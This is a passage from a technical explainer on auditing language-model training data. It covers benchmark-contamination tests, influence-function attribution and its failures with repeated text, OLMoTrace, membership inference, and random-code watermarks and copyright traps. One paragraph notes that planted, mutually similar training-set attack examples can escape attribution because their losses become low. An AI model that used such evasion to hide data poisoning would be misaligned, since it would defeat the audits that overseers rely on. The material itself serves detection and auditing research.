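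Ruby also distorts the overall average. Yi-Coder's average perplexity over the five languages is 9.10, well above its 5.44 on TestGenEval, an existing benchmark for Python tests. This makes the new benchmark look less exposed, but without Ruby the average is 4.65, lower than on TestGenEval. The same reversal occurs with Codestral. An auditor would need comparable unseen tests for each language before interpreting any of these values.

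### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for unseen items by comparing a benchmark with itself. Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order, which is often arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and will then find the published order more probable than other orders. The test has four steps:

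1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability of the resulting text.
2. Shuffle the items m times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one. Call this number k.
4. Compute p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If the model never trained on the file and the order is arbitrary, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffles. If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. So without contamination, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time.

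Familiarity with the items cancels out when an audit compares the published version of a benchmark with shuffled versions. Suppose a model has trained on the Wikipedia passages behind a benchmark but never on the benchmark itself. This training might raise the log-probability of the published version from −9,000 to −7,000, but it would raise that of the shuffled versions by about as much, because they contain the same passages.

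With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, however strong the evidence. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a version that divides the file into groups of neighbouring items. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then test whether the average difference across groups is above zero. If four groups had differences of 2, 1, 3 and 2, the mean would be 2 with a standard error of 0.41, and a one-sided t-test would give p = 0.008. In practice, the test worked best with 10 to 20 groups.

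To see how many copies the test needs, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets inserted. They could not detect the three sets inserted only once, for which the second version gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For sets inserted ten or more times, p was below one in ten billion. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

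### When the order test fails

The guarantee against false positives depends on the published order being arbitrary. SQuAD's file doesn't meet this condition because it groups questions by article and passage. If each item includes its passage, a model can predict the passage more easily when the previous item contains the same one. It would therefore assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it had never been trained on the file. An auditor could shuffle whole articles instead, if their order is arbitrary.

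Oren and colleagues checked their test for false positives by running it on models that could not have seen the benchmarks. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and the test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which had trained only on biomedical literature. The team excluded those files. They found little sign of contamination across eight benchmarks and four general-purpose models. The clearest result was p = 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC, which is borderline given that they ran about 30 tests.

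*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination, at a significance level of 0.001, in every open model tested except the Gemma base model. One flagged dataset, XQuAD, has the same grouping problem because it consists of translated SQuAD passages and questions. But grouping should help any model, so it can't easily explain why the Gemma base model passed. The benchmarks may have been in the instruction-tuned models' later training data. Testing the same files on a model that was certainly not trained on them would help separate these explanations.

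A negative result from the order test doesn't rule out contamination. The test can't detect a leak of the source passages, as Oren and colleagues acknowledge, using SQuAD as their example. Braun points out that it also misses paraphrased items, items in a different format and items that appeared one at a time in the training data. A developer who shuffled the file before training on it would normally escape detection too. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the items in their published order, but not how much this raised its score.

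### Contamination without memorized answers

Auditors who have access only to a model's outputs can use a method called CDD. The model answers each question once by always choosing the most likely token, then 50 more times with some randomness. If many of the random answers nearly match the first, the question is flagged as contaminated. When answers are cut off at 100 tokens, a near match differs from the first answer by at most five token edits.

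*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on randomly chosen test items, so the contamination is known. The table gives the accuracy of three methods on the maths benchmark GSM8K for the 410-million-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time. The first two rows use LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters.

| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
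|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 0.19% of parameters | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, 5.9% of parameters | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training passed over the data three times, so each item appeared 30 times when the data contained ten copies of it. After the lightest fine-tuning, the model's answers still varied, and CDD detected no contamination. Sela had chosen the detection threshold that gave CDD its best accuracy on the test data. Even so, across three benchmarks, CDD's accuracy exceeded 0.55 in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity.

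Perplexity worked well here because Sela had divided the items at random, which allowed a fair comparison that auditors of released models can rarely make. CDD could also raise false alarms over common text, since a model completing a famous quotation will give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it has seen the test question.

### Matched controls and sufficient power

An audit that finds nothing may have examined a clean benchmark or may have been too weak to find the leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate this weakness before the audit. They take items that a model is known to have seen and matched items that it has not, and compute a score's efficacy,

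e = |mean for seen items − mean for unseen items| / (standard deviation for unseen items).

If a fraction α of the benchmark leaked, an auditor who accepts a 5% false positive rate and wants an 80% chance of detection needs about

(2.486 / (α × e))²

test items, along with plenty of unseen items for comparison. With an efficacy of 0.5 and a tenth of the benchmark leaked, that comes to about 2,500 items, more than many benchmarks contain. With 1,000 items, the audit could reliably detect a leak only if it affected at least 16% of them.

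An auditor needs far more items to detect a single exposure during pretraining. When Banaei and colleagues compared members with equally difficult non-members, the AUC of the loss was 0.519. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.07. The auditor would need roughly 1,400 items even if the whole benchmark had leaked, and roughly 140,000 if a tenth had.

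The formula overestimates the chance of detection in small audits. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine settings with well-matched items, and the actual chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. When they chose sample sizes by simulating the actual test instead, detection rates were 78.5% to 92% in eight of the settings. In the ninth, the simulations did not yield a recommended sample size.

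As with membership tests, none of this helps if the seen and unseen items can be told apart by their text alone. When Shihab and colleagues took the two groups from different corpora, a blind baseline, which used only the text, separated them with an AUC of 0.95. When they split a single corpus at random, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

They also used SQuAD to measure how different kinds of leakage affect the loss. They continued training a small Pythia model with 200 items inserted four times each, in one of four forms, and compared the loss on these items with the loss on 200 held-out items. To remove differences unrelated to the insertion, they subtracted the same gap in a clean model, trained without the items. The values are averages over five training runs, scaled by the variation in the clean model's scores.

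| Inserted form | Effect on the loss score |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Same words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

Loss can therefore reveal paraphrased leaks that an exact search would miss. The ranking is less certain than it looks because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks and the four forms differ in length. The contaminated model seemed to show an effect of 0.19 on the answer-only items, but the researchers found the same gap in the clean model. Without the clean model for comparison, an auditor would have taken the gap as evidence of a leak, although the leak had no measurable effect.

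### Probes of internal activations

Having seen a test item might affect a model's activations even when it barely affects the output. Researchers have looked for this effect with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to separate items suspected of being in the training data from items the model has not seen. But a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including subject or date. It should also use activations from before the answer appears in the input, because otherwise it may detect that the answer is easy for the model to predict.

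Braun first used a control classifier based only on the text. On WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different periods, the control's accuracy was about 0.86, so he drew no conclusion from the probe's results there. On matched parts of the Pile, the control's accuracy was 0.49 to 0.52, and the probe's results showed no sign of membership.

The probe mainly measures how the separation between the two groups changes from layer to layer. Differences in wording are already visible in the first layer, whereas a memory of the items should appear later. But wording differences can also become easier or harder to detect in later layers. To estimate this effect, Braun divides the unseen items into two groups, measures how their separation changes across layers, and subtracts that change.

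Braun applied the method to the models from the order-test experiments that had trained on 7 or 50 copies of 1,000 PIQA items. Oren and colleagues had chosen those items at random from a larger file, so the rest of the file was a fair comparison, and the text-only control scored at most 0.515. One of four tests seemed to detect the contamination (p = 0.0075), but in the model trained on 7 copies rather than the one trained on 50. The subtracted pattern also varied more between random divisions than the test had allowed for. Accounting for this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reported no detection.

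With 50 copies of the same benchmark, the order test gave a p-value too small for the researchers' software to distinguish from zero. The contamination was very clearly detectable from the model's predictions, but the probe failed to detect it.

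## Why repeated text misleads training data attribution

Proof that a text was in the training data doesn't show that it caused a particular output. Training data attribution is meant to identify what did, usually by scoring each training document for its effect on that output. When a text appears many times in the data, its copies can get low or misleading scores even if together they determine what the model writes.

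### From leave-one-out to influence functions

In the ideal experiment, leave-one-out retraining, researchers train the model again without one document and measure how much the loss on a chosen output changes. That output, together with its prompt, is the query. Since this is impractical for every document, researchers estimate the change from the finished model with influence functions. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a document d and a query q, the score is

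influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(d) is the document gradient. It has one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss on d changes as that weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the document gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if d were missing. They move least where the curvature is steep, because there the other documents strongly constrain them.
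- ∇L(q) is the query gradient, which converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query.

Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much the query's loss would rise if d were removed. Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training documents. If the gradient for d is 3, the Hessian is 6 and the query gradient is 4, the score is 3 × 4 / 6 = 2, so removing d should raise the loss by 0.002.

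For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. EK-FAC approximates it for each layer using two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first use of EK-FAC for this purpose and the first use of influence functions on language models with at least 810 million parameters. TRAK and TrackStar compress the gradients by random projection and estimate H from the compressed gradients. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) added another compression step and scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, but did not score its pretraining data.

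The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. But repeated text would make attribution misleading even if the estimates were perfect.

### How 100 copies share the credit

Suppose a simple model predicts the word after a phrase by counting which words follow it in the training documents. The phrase occurs in 110 documents. In 100 of them, all copies of one page, the next word is "harbour". One unrelated document also continues with "harbour", and nine continue with other words. The model therefore gives "harbour" a probability of 101/110.

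| Documents removed | Probability of "harbour" | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.918 | 0 |
| One copy | 0.917 | +0.0008 |
| All 100 copies | 0.100 | +2.217 |
| One document with another word | 0.927 | −0.0091 |

The copies together determine the output, but removing any one of them barely changes it. The effects of removing each copy alone add up to 0.08, less than 4% of the effect of removing all 100 at once. Removing any one of the nine documents with a different word has an effect 11 times as large as removing one copy, in the opposite direction.

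For this model, the formula estimates the effect of one copy at 0.00081, which is almost exactly right, so its approximation does not cause the problem. As with counterfactual memorization, the problem comes from considering one document at a time. Exact copies also have identical gradients and therefore identical scores, so a publisher cannot use the formula to determine whether the model learned a passage from the publisher's copy or from someone else's.

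In linear regression, the gap between single and joint effects has an exact size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that if the data contain c copies of a point, then

(effect of removing all copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

Here h is the leverage of one copy, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for a point depends on that point's own value. With 100 copies, h can be at most 0.01. If h is 0.001, removing all the copies has 111 times the effect of removing one. If h is 0.0099, so that the copies almost completely determine the prediction, removing them all has about 9,900 times the effect.

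Summing scores can also exaggerate a group's effect. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that adding two near-duplicates to the training data has roughly the same effect as adding one. In the counting model, adding the first copy to the ten other documents lowers the loss by 0.60. Summing that over 100 copies gives 60, but adding all 100 lowers the loss by only 2.2. The sum is too high when the estimate starts from a model trained without the copies, and too low when it starts from a model trained on them, as it does for an auditor who wants to explain a finished model.

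If someone has already grouped the copies, summed scores can still help compare groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes an experiment in which Koh, Ang and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, removed each group and retrained. The sums ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the effects. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the researchers constructed counterexamples in which the agreement does not hold.

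Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of documents in a group, and this term is larger when both documents would shift the model in similar ways. Their estimates matched actual retraining better than plain sums did in six tests, the largest on a small image network. They also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. That result shows the method can pick useful data, but not that it can identify what caused an output.

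Finding the decisive group is harder still, because there are too many possible groups to check them all. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm, but only for problems with a particular mathematical form, such as partly linear regression.

### Why well-learned text has small gradients

A document's score also depends on how well the model already predicts its tokens. The usual training loss for a token with probability p is −log p, also known as cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which compares the token's probability with that of all other tokens together. By the chain rule, their gradients are

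∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

and

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / p − ∇p / (1 − p) = −∇p / (p(1 − p)).

Multiplying the second gradient by (1 − p) gives the first, so

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

A token's cross-entropy gradient and log-odds gradient point in the same direction and differ only in length, by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so for the same log-odds gradient, the well-predicted token has a cross-entropy gradient 50 times smaller. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this identity to improve attribution in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They also prove that the log-odds gradient doesn't vanish, since its length at the model's output scores is always between 1 and the square root of 2.

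When a query has a one-word answer, a small query gradient doesn't change the ranking of documents, because it shrinks every document's score by the same proportion, but small gradients within the documents do change it. Suppose one token in a document states the answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, while the 99 tokens around it each have a probability of 0.5. If the log-odds gradients of all 100 tokens are equally long, each surrounding token contributes a gradient 50 times as long as the answer token's.

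For repeated text, this is closely related to the sharing of credit. In the counting model, the estimated effect of one copy is exactly (1 − p)/101, so as the number of copies grows, p approaches 1 and the estimated effect of each copy shrinks. This correctly estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining, but it is a poor guide to where the model learned the text, because the gradients come from the finished model. The same documents may have had large gradients early in training, before the model had learned what they contain.

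*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this a "low-loss penalty". An attacker who plants similar examples may escape detection because the examples lower each other's loss. The paper proposes scaling every gradient to the same length. TracIn, another approach, adds up gradient products from checkpoints saved during training, when the loss was still higher.

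Fine-tuning complicates attribution because the base model may already have learned some of the material. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averages the scores over several stages of fine-tuning and subtracts the score under the base model. In tests that traced false statements in summaries back to corrupted training examples, the method reached an average AUC of 0.916. The subtraction needs a model from before the relevant training, which for pretraining data would be an untrained model.

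### Unrelated documents at the top of the ranking

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as on how closely their directions agree. Suppose, ignoring the Hessian, that a relevant document's gradient has a length of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the query gradient, while an irrelevant document's gradient has a length of 40 and a similarity of 0.1. If the query gradient has a length of 1, the relevant document scores 1.6 and the irrelevant one scores 4. The irrelevant document could also outrank relevant ones for many other queries.

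In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found that the examples with the highest influence scores were often outliers or mislabelled. They proposed judging an example's effect on the query relative to its effect on the model as a whole. The usual way to do this is gradient normalization, which divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction affects the score. In the example, the relevant document then scores higher, 0.8 to 0.1.

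The best evidence for normalization at scale comes from TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes over C4 and scored all 365 million of its passages for 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in. TrackStar normalizes the gradients and gives less weight to features the queries share, because otherwise many top results match only the wording of the question.

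The researchers compared it with simpler gradient methods and with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The middle column of the table gives the share of facts stated in at least one of their top ten passages. For the last column, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the average change in the probability of the answer.

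| Method | Fact stated in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gradients without normalization | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradients with normalization | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Without normalization, TrackStar often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Normalization removed most but not all of them. When asked for the language of "Présent", the model wrongly answered "English". One of TrackStar's top passages for this answer repeated, many times, a notice that an entry "is only available in" English and other languages. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so weakly relevant text can add up to a close match when it is repeated many times.

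Normalization also has a side effect on very short texts, where a single name can determine the direction of the whole gradient. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) reports that 22% of the top results for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned one of the right names.

Normalizing a whole document's gradient also does not fix an imbalance between its tokens. If the token that states the answer has a tiny gradient compared with its neighbours, it still does after normalization.

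### One fact in 50 documents

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, published in October 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, so that only their documents could have taught it the answers. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value. The function names and values were tokens absent from the model's original vocabulary. The other task used arbitrary rules for sending objects to a "Cedar" or "Birch" queue, depending on one property, such as whether a suitcase is torn.

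For the function task, another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They measured the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among the N highest-scoring documents. With 50 facts, random guessing would find 2% of a fact's documents at every N, so a change in the score as N grows wouldn't come from a change in the chance level.

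On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 when the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods, including TracIn and TrackStar, stayed below 0.35 throughout. Increasing the number of facts had a weaker effect, so the larger corpus alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

The team also added distractors, lines in the same format as the query but about a different function. TRAK's recall then fell to nearly zero at every N. BM25 did well throughout because the query and the right documents share a unique function name, which ordinary facts don't have.

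Scores for individual tokens showed that the relevant evidence was concentrated in a few tokens and that averaging over the document drowned it out. Yu and colleagues therefore made two changes. They replaced the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient, removing the factor of (1 − p), and they averaged only the highest token scores in each document. These are the results for a plain gradient product with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

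| Loss used for the documents | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across all six methods and all settings. TrackStar gained the least, though the version tested lacked some of the original's corrections, including the one for features that queries share.

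The researchers also tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of real facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the most documents removed, the log-odds gradient increased the accuracy loss from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, so the benefit of that change may depend on how CATT's documents are written.

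A log-odds score no longer estimates the effect of removing one document, because it is designed to leave out the factor that gives well-learned text little weight. It seems to be better at finding documents that matter as a group, which is often more useful for repeated text.

However, the repeated text in CATT is paraphrased rather than copied exactly. Exact copies would all receive the same score and move up or down the ranking together, so neither change would separate them. The benchmark also tests fine-tuning on at most a few thousand documents, with one-token answers. A pretraining corpus contains millions of documents that mention the same names, and the model trains on them interspersed with everything else in the corpus.

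### Common facts in pretraining data

TrackStar's results suggest that repetition causes a similar problem in pretraining. Chang and colleagues grouped facts by how many C4 passages mention both names involved. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top results stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with 10,000 or more, even though far more relevant passages were available. The researchers suggest that the model learned these facts early and that their gradients had become small by the end of training. They also found that some queries for the most frequent facts were badly formed, such as "City is located in the following country", so small gradients may explain only part of the drop.

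BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but a further training step on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar selected. Sentences that state the fact may still have mattered a lot in training, because an extra training step measures only the effect of one more exposure, and repeating a fact the model has already learned well changes its predictions little.

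Retraining gives more direct evidence. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported experiments with small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In the experiments on facts, they trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. They examined only the facts that the first model knew and the second did not.

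Of the roughly 660 questions that the first model answered correctly, the second model got only 261 wrong. The remaining text was enough for it to choose the right answer from a list for the other 400 or so. Even for the 261, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one.

Attribution methods aren't necessarily wrong when they return a sentence that mentions only France. A model that has read "France" thousands of times may favour it as an answer to any question about countries, and such a sentence adds to that tendency. Chang and colleagues found similar cases. For example, the top result for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a passage about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. An influential document may therefore have nothing to do with the source of a claim. The methods did better on some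 grammatical patterns. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top results contained the pattern.

Removing top-ranked documents can also have less effect than their scores suggest. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic output in a small Pythia model. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text had contributed to the documents' scores. When the team instead penalized the most suspicious 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. This supports CATT's finding about diluted evidence in a model trained from scratch.

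### What OLMoTrace finds

A simpler approach skips gradients and looks for the output's wording in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such a tool, *OLMoTrace*, for the Allen Institute's open models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, using the same kind of sorted index that developers use to find repeated passages. A typical response takes about 4.5 seconds. The search has five steps:

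1. Find the longest stretches of the response, or spans, that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keep the spans with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if more than ten contain it.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts from the same document.
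5. Rank the documents by their BM25 similarity to the prompt and response.

The second step favours long spans and rare words because it multiplies the corpus frequencies of a span's tokens and ranks the smallest product first. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus have a product of 10⁻²⁰, while four one-in-a-million tokens have a product of 10⁻²⁴, so the shorter span ranks first. Liu and colleagues found that this ranking led to more relevant documents than ranking by length alone.

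But the product measures how rare the words are, not how rare the phrase is. Twenty ordinary words from a famous speech can have a product of 10⁻⁴⁰ even if thousands of pages quote them. The tool then displays ten of those pages at random. If 7,000 documents contain the sentence and 40 come from one archive, the chance that any of the ten comes from the archive is only about 6%, so a user who sees ten other websites learns almost nothing about the archive's role.

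Liu and colleagues warn that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. The search does not use the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the same text. In one of their examples, the model solves a competition problem, and a line of its solution that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 also appears in its later training data. The model may have memorized the line, or it may have done the calculation and written it in the standard notation. Finding out which would require retraining the model without the line and its many equivalents.

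The lack of a match isn't evidence that text is independent of the training data either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better on 7-token excerpts, which rarely contained a changed name.

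## Audit designs that can show what a model learned from particular data

Membership scores, recited passages and attribution scores do not show how the model would have behaved without the disputed document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can determine this for a large commercial model, so a membership score cannot prove that the developer used a particular text. They also describe conditions under which an auditor does not need a model trained without the document. The simplest way to meet these conditions is for the publisher to make a random choice before releasing the text.

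### Why a membership score is not proof

A writer who uses a test to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on the writer's text needs to give the judge the test's false positive rate. This is the chance that the test would flag the model even if the developer had not used the text. Zhang and colleagues define it with a thought experiment in which the developer collects a dataset that includes the text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the text before training. The false positive rate is the share of models trained after removal that the test would flag. Measuring it would mean training many models on the developer's data without the text. Outsiders seldom know the data or the training procedure, and training even one such model would cost too much.

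Auditors therefore usually test one model on many other texts instead of many models on one text. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this underestimates the false positive rate. Suppose that half of the models trained without the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, and that every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 flags none of the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but for the disputed text it is 50%. The rate is even higher for a famous speech, because nearly every model has a low loss on it, whether or not its developer used the disputed copy.

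One proposed solution is to compare texts from just before the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data, with texts from just after it. This reduces differences in subject and vocabulary. But the developer may have last collected a website a year before the official cutoff, so the site's texts from just before the cutoff would not be in the training data. Some developers, including OpenAI, also acknowledge using some data from after the cutoff. And the comparison covers only recent texts, which have had little time to spread across the web.

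Another proposal uses an author's unpublished drafts as the non-members. Zhang and colleagues respond with a thought experiment about Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would probably still give the published text a lower loss than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To measure the false positive rate properly, an auditor would need a model trained on a web where everyone had always written about Leo Osborne.

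The same objection applies to less formal evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. A model could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

### Limiting the share of false accusations

Some researchers aim for a weaker guarantee that covers a whole set of accusations. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present a method that can be added to existing membership tests to limit the expected share of false accusations among flagged texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) pursues a similar guarantee for models whose training is secret.

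Such methods still require the test's scores for texts outside the training data (non-members), so unsuitable non-members can undermine them too. Yang and colleagues try to estimate the missing scores, but their assumptions are weakest for famous text.

Even with good non-members, an audit that strictly limits false accusations may identify few members. Banaei and colleagues had matched non-members and a nearly ideal comparison model that no outside auditor would have. They aimed for at most 5% of accusations to be false in pools where half the documents were members. With their main score, they identified none of the 4,832 members. With a refined version, which divides each document's score by its estimated noise, they identified 54 on average, along with 3 non-members. When members made up 5% of the pool or less, they identified practically none with the refined version.

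Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the main score detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% of arXiv papers at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Ranking a randomly chosen insertion

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding something random to a text before releasing it. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random codes of equal length, picks one at random and puts it at the end of an article, where it is readable by web crawlers but hidden from visitors. Later, an auditor computes a model's loss on the article with each code. If the published code has one of the five lowest losses, the p-value is at most 5/1,000, or 0.005.

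Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any model that is independent of the draw. However oddly the model behaves, only five codes can occupy the five lowest places, and each code had the same chance of being published. In general, if the auditor accuses the developer whenever the published variant ranks among the first k of N variants,

false positive rate ≤ k/N.

The auditor doesn't need a second model or a set of non-members. Oren and colleagues' order test for benchmarks uses the same idea, with the published order of the examples in place of the code.

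The code comes last, so the text before it has exactly the same loss in all 1,000 versions. If 5,000 other pages quote the article, that loss falls by the same amount in every version, so the article's popularity cancels out when the versions are compared. The published code has an advantage only if the model has learned something about that code.

The number of possible codes can be much larger. If the code is a nine-digit number, the auditor can compare the published number with 999 others drawn at random. A publisher who tests 200 articles separately should use a threshold stricter than p = 0.005, since about one article would reach that level by chance.

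The random draw that selects the planted text must not affect any other text in the training data. A hero's name fails this condition even if the author chose it at random, because people write about the hero. A hidden, meaningless string is much safer. The comparison strings must come from the same draw. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes using a t-test to compare a model's probabilities on planted text with those on matched control queries. If controls written afterwards differ systematically from the planted text, the test has the same weakness as one with badly chosen non-members.

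This design requires the publisher to act before release and the auditor to have the model's token probabilities. A positive result supports the claim that the model trained on text containing the published code. It does not show that the developer took the text from the publisher's website, because mirror sites may have copied the code along with the article. Using a different code for each outlet would help identify the source if copies keep the code. The method also cannot show who supplied wording that was already common on the web before the publisher marked a copy.

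### How many repetitions a mark needs

The random draw limits false positives even if the model has learned almost nothing about the mark, but training can be detected only if the mark leaves a strong enough trace. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same random string to many documents and trained models on 100 million tokens of text. Detection improved with the number of marked documents, with little further gain after about 200. Longer strings helped because averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation in loss between unpublished strings. Marks became harder to detect as the training data grew, but detection remained strong if the model grew as well.

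Wei and colleagues tested a much larger model, the open 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using SHA hashes that were already in its training data. A SHA hash is a random-looking string computed from a file, often to check that the file is intact. The researchers could reliably detect hashes from Stack Exchange in BLOOM if they had occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

They also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers can't see but which changes the tokens. The word "have" is one token for GPT-2 but becomes three or four when some of its letters are replaced. Marking a copy of a famous speech this way could distinguish it from all the unmarked copies. However, marks from different publishers weakened each other, and a developer can remove them by converting the lookalikes back to ordinary letters.

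In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested "traps" made of generated text, named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copiers. They used CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The researchers inserted a different trap at random places in each of several thousand public-domain books, and compared these traps with others generated the same way but never inserted. The table gives the AUC for the ratio of the model's loss to a reference model's loss.

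| Trap length | 1 repetition | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

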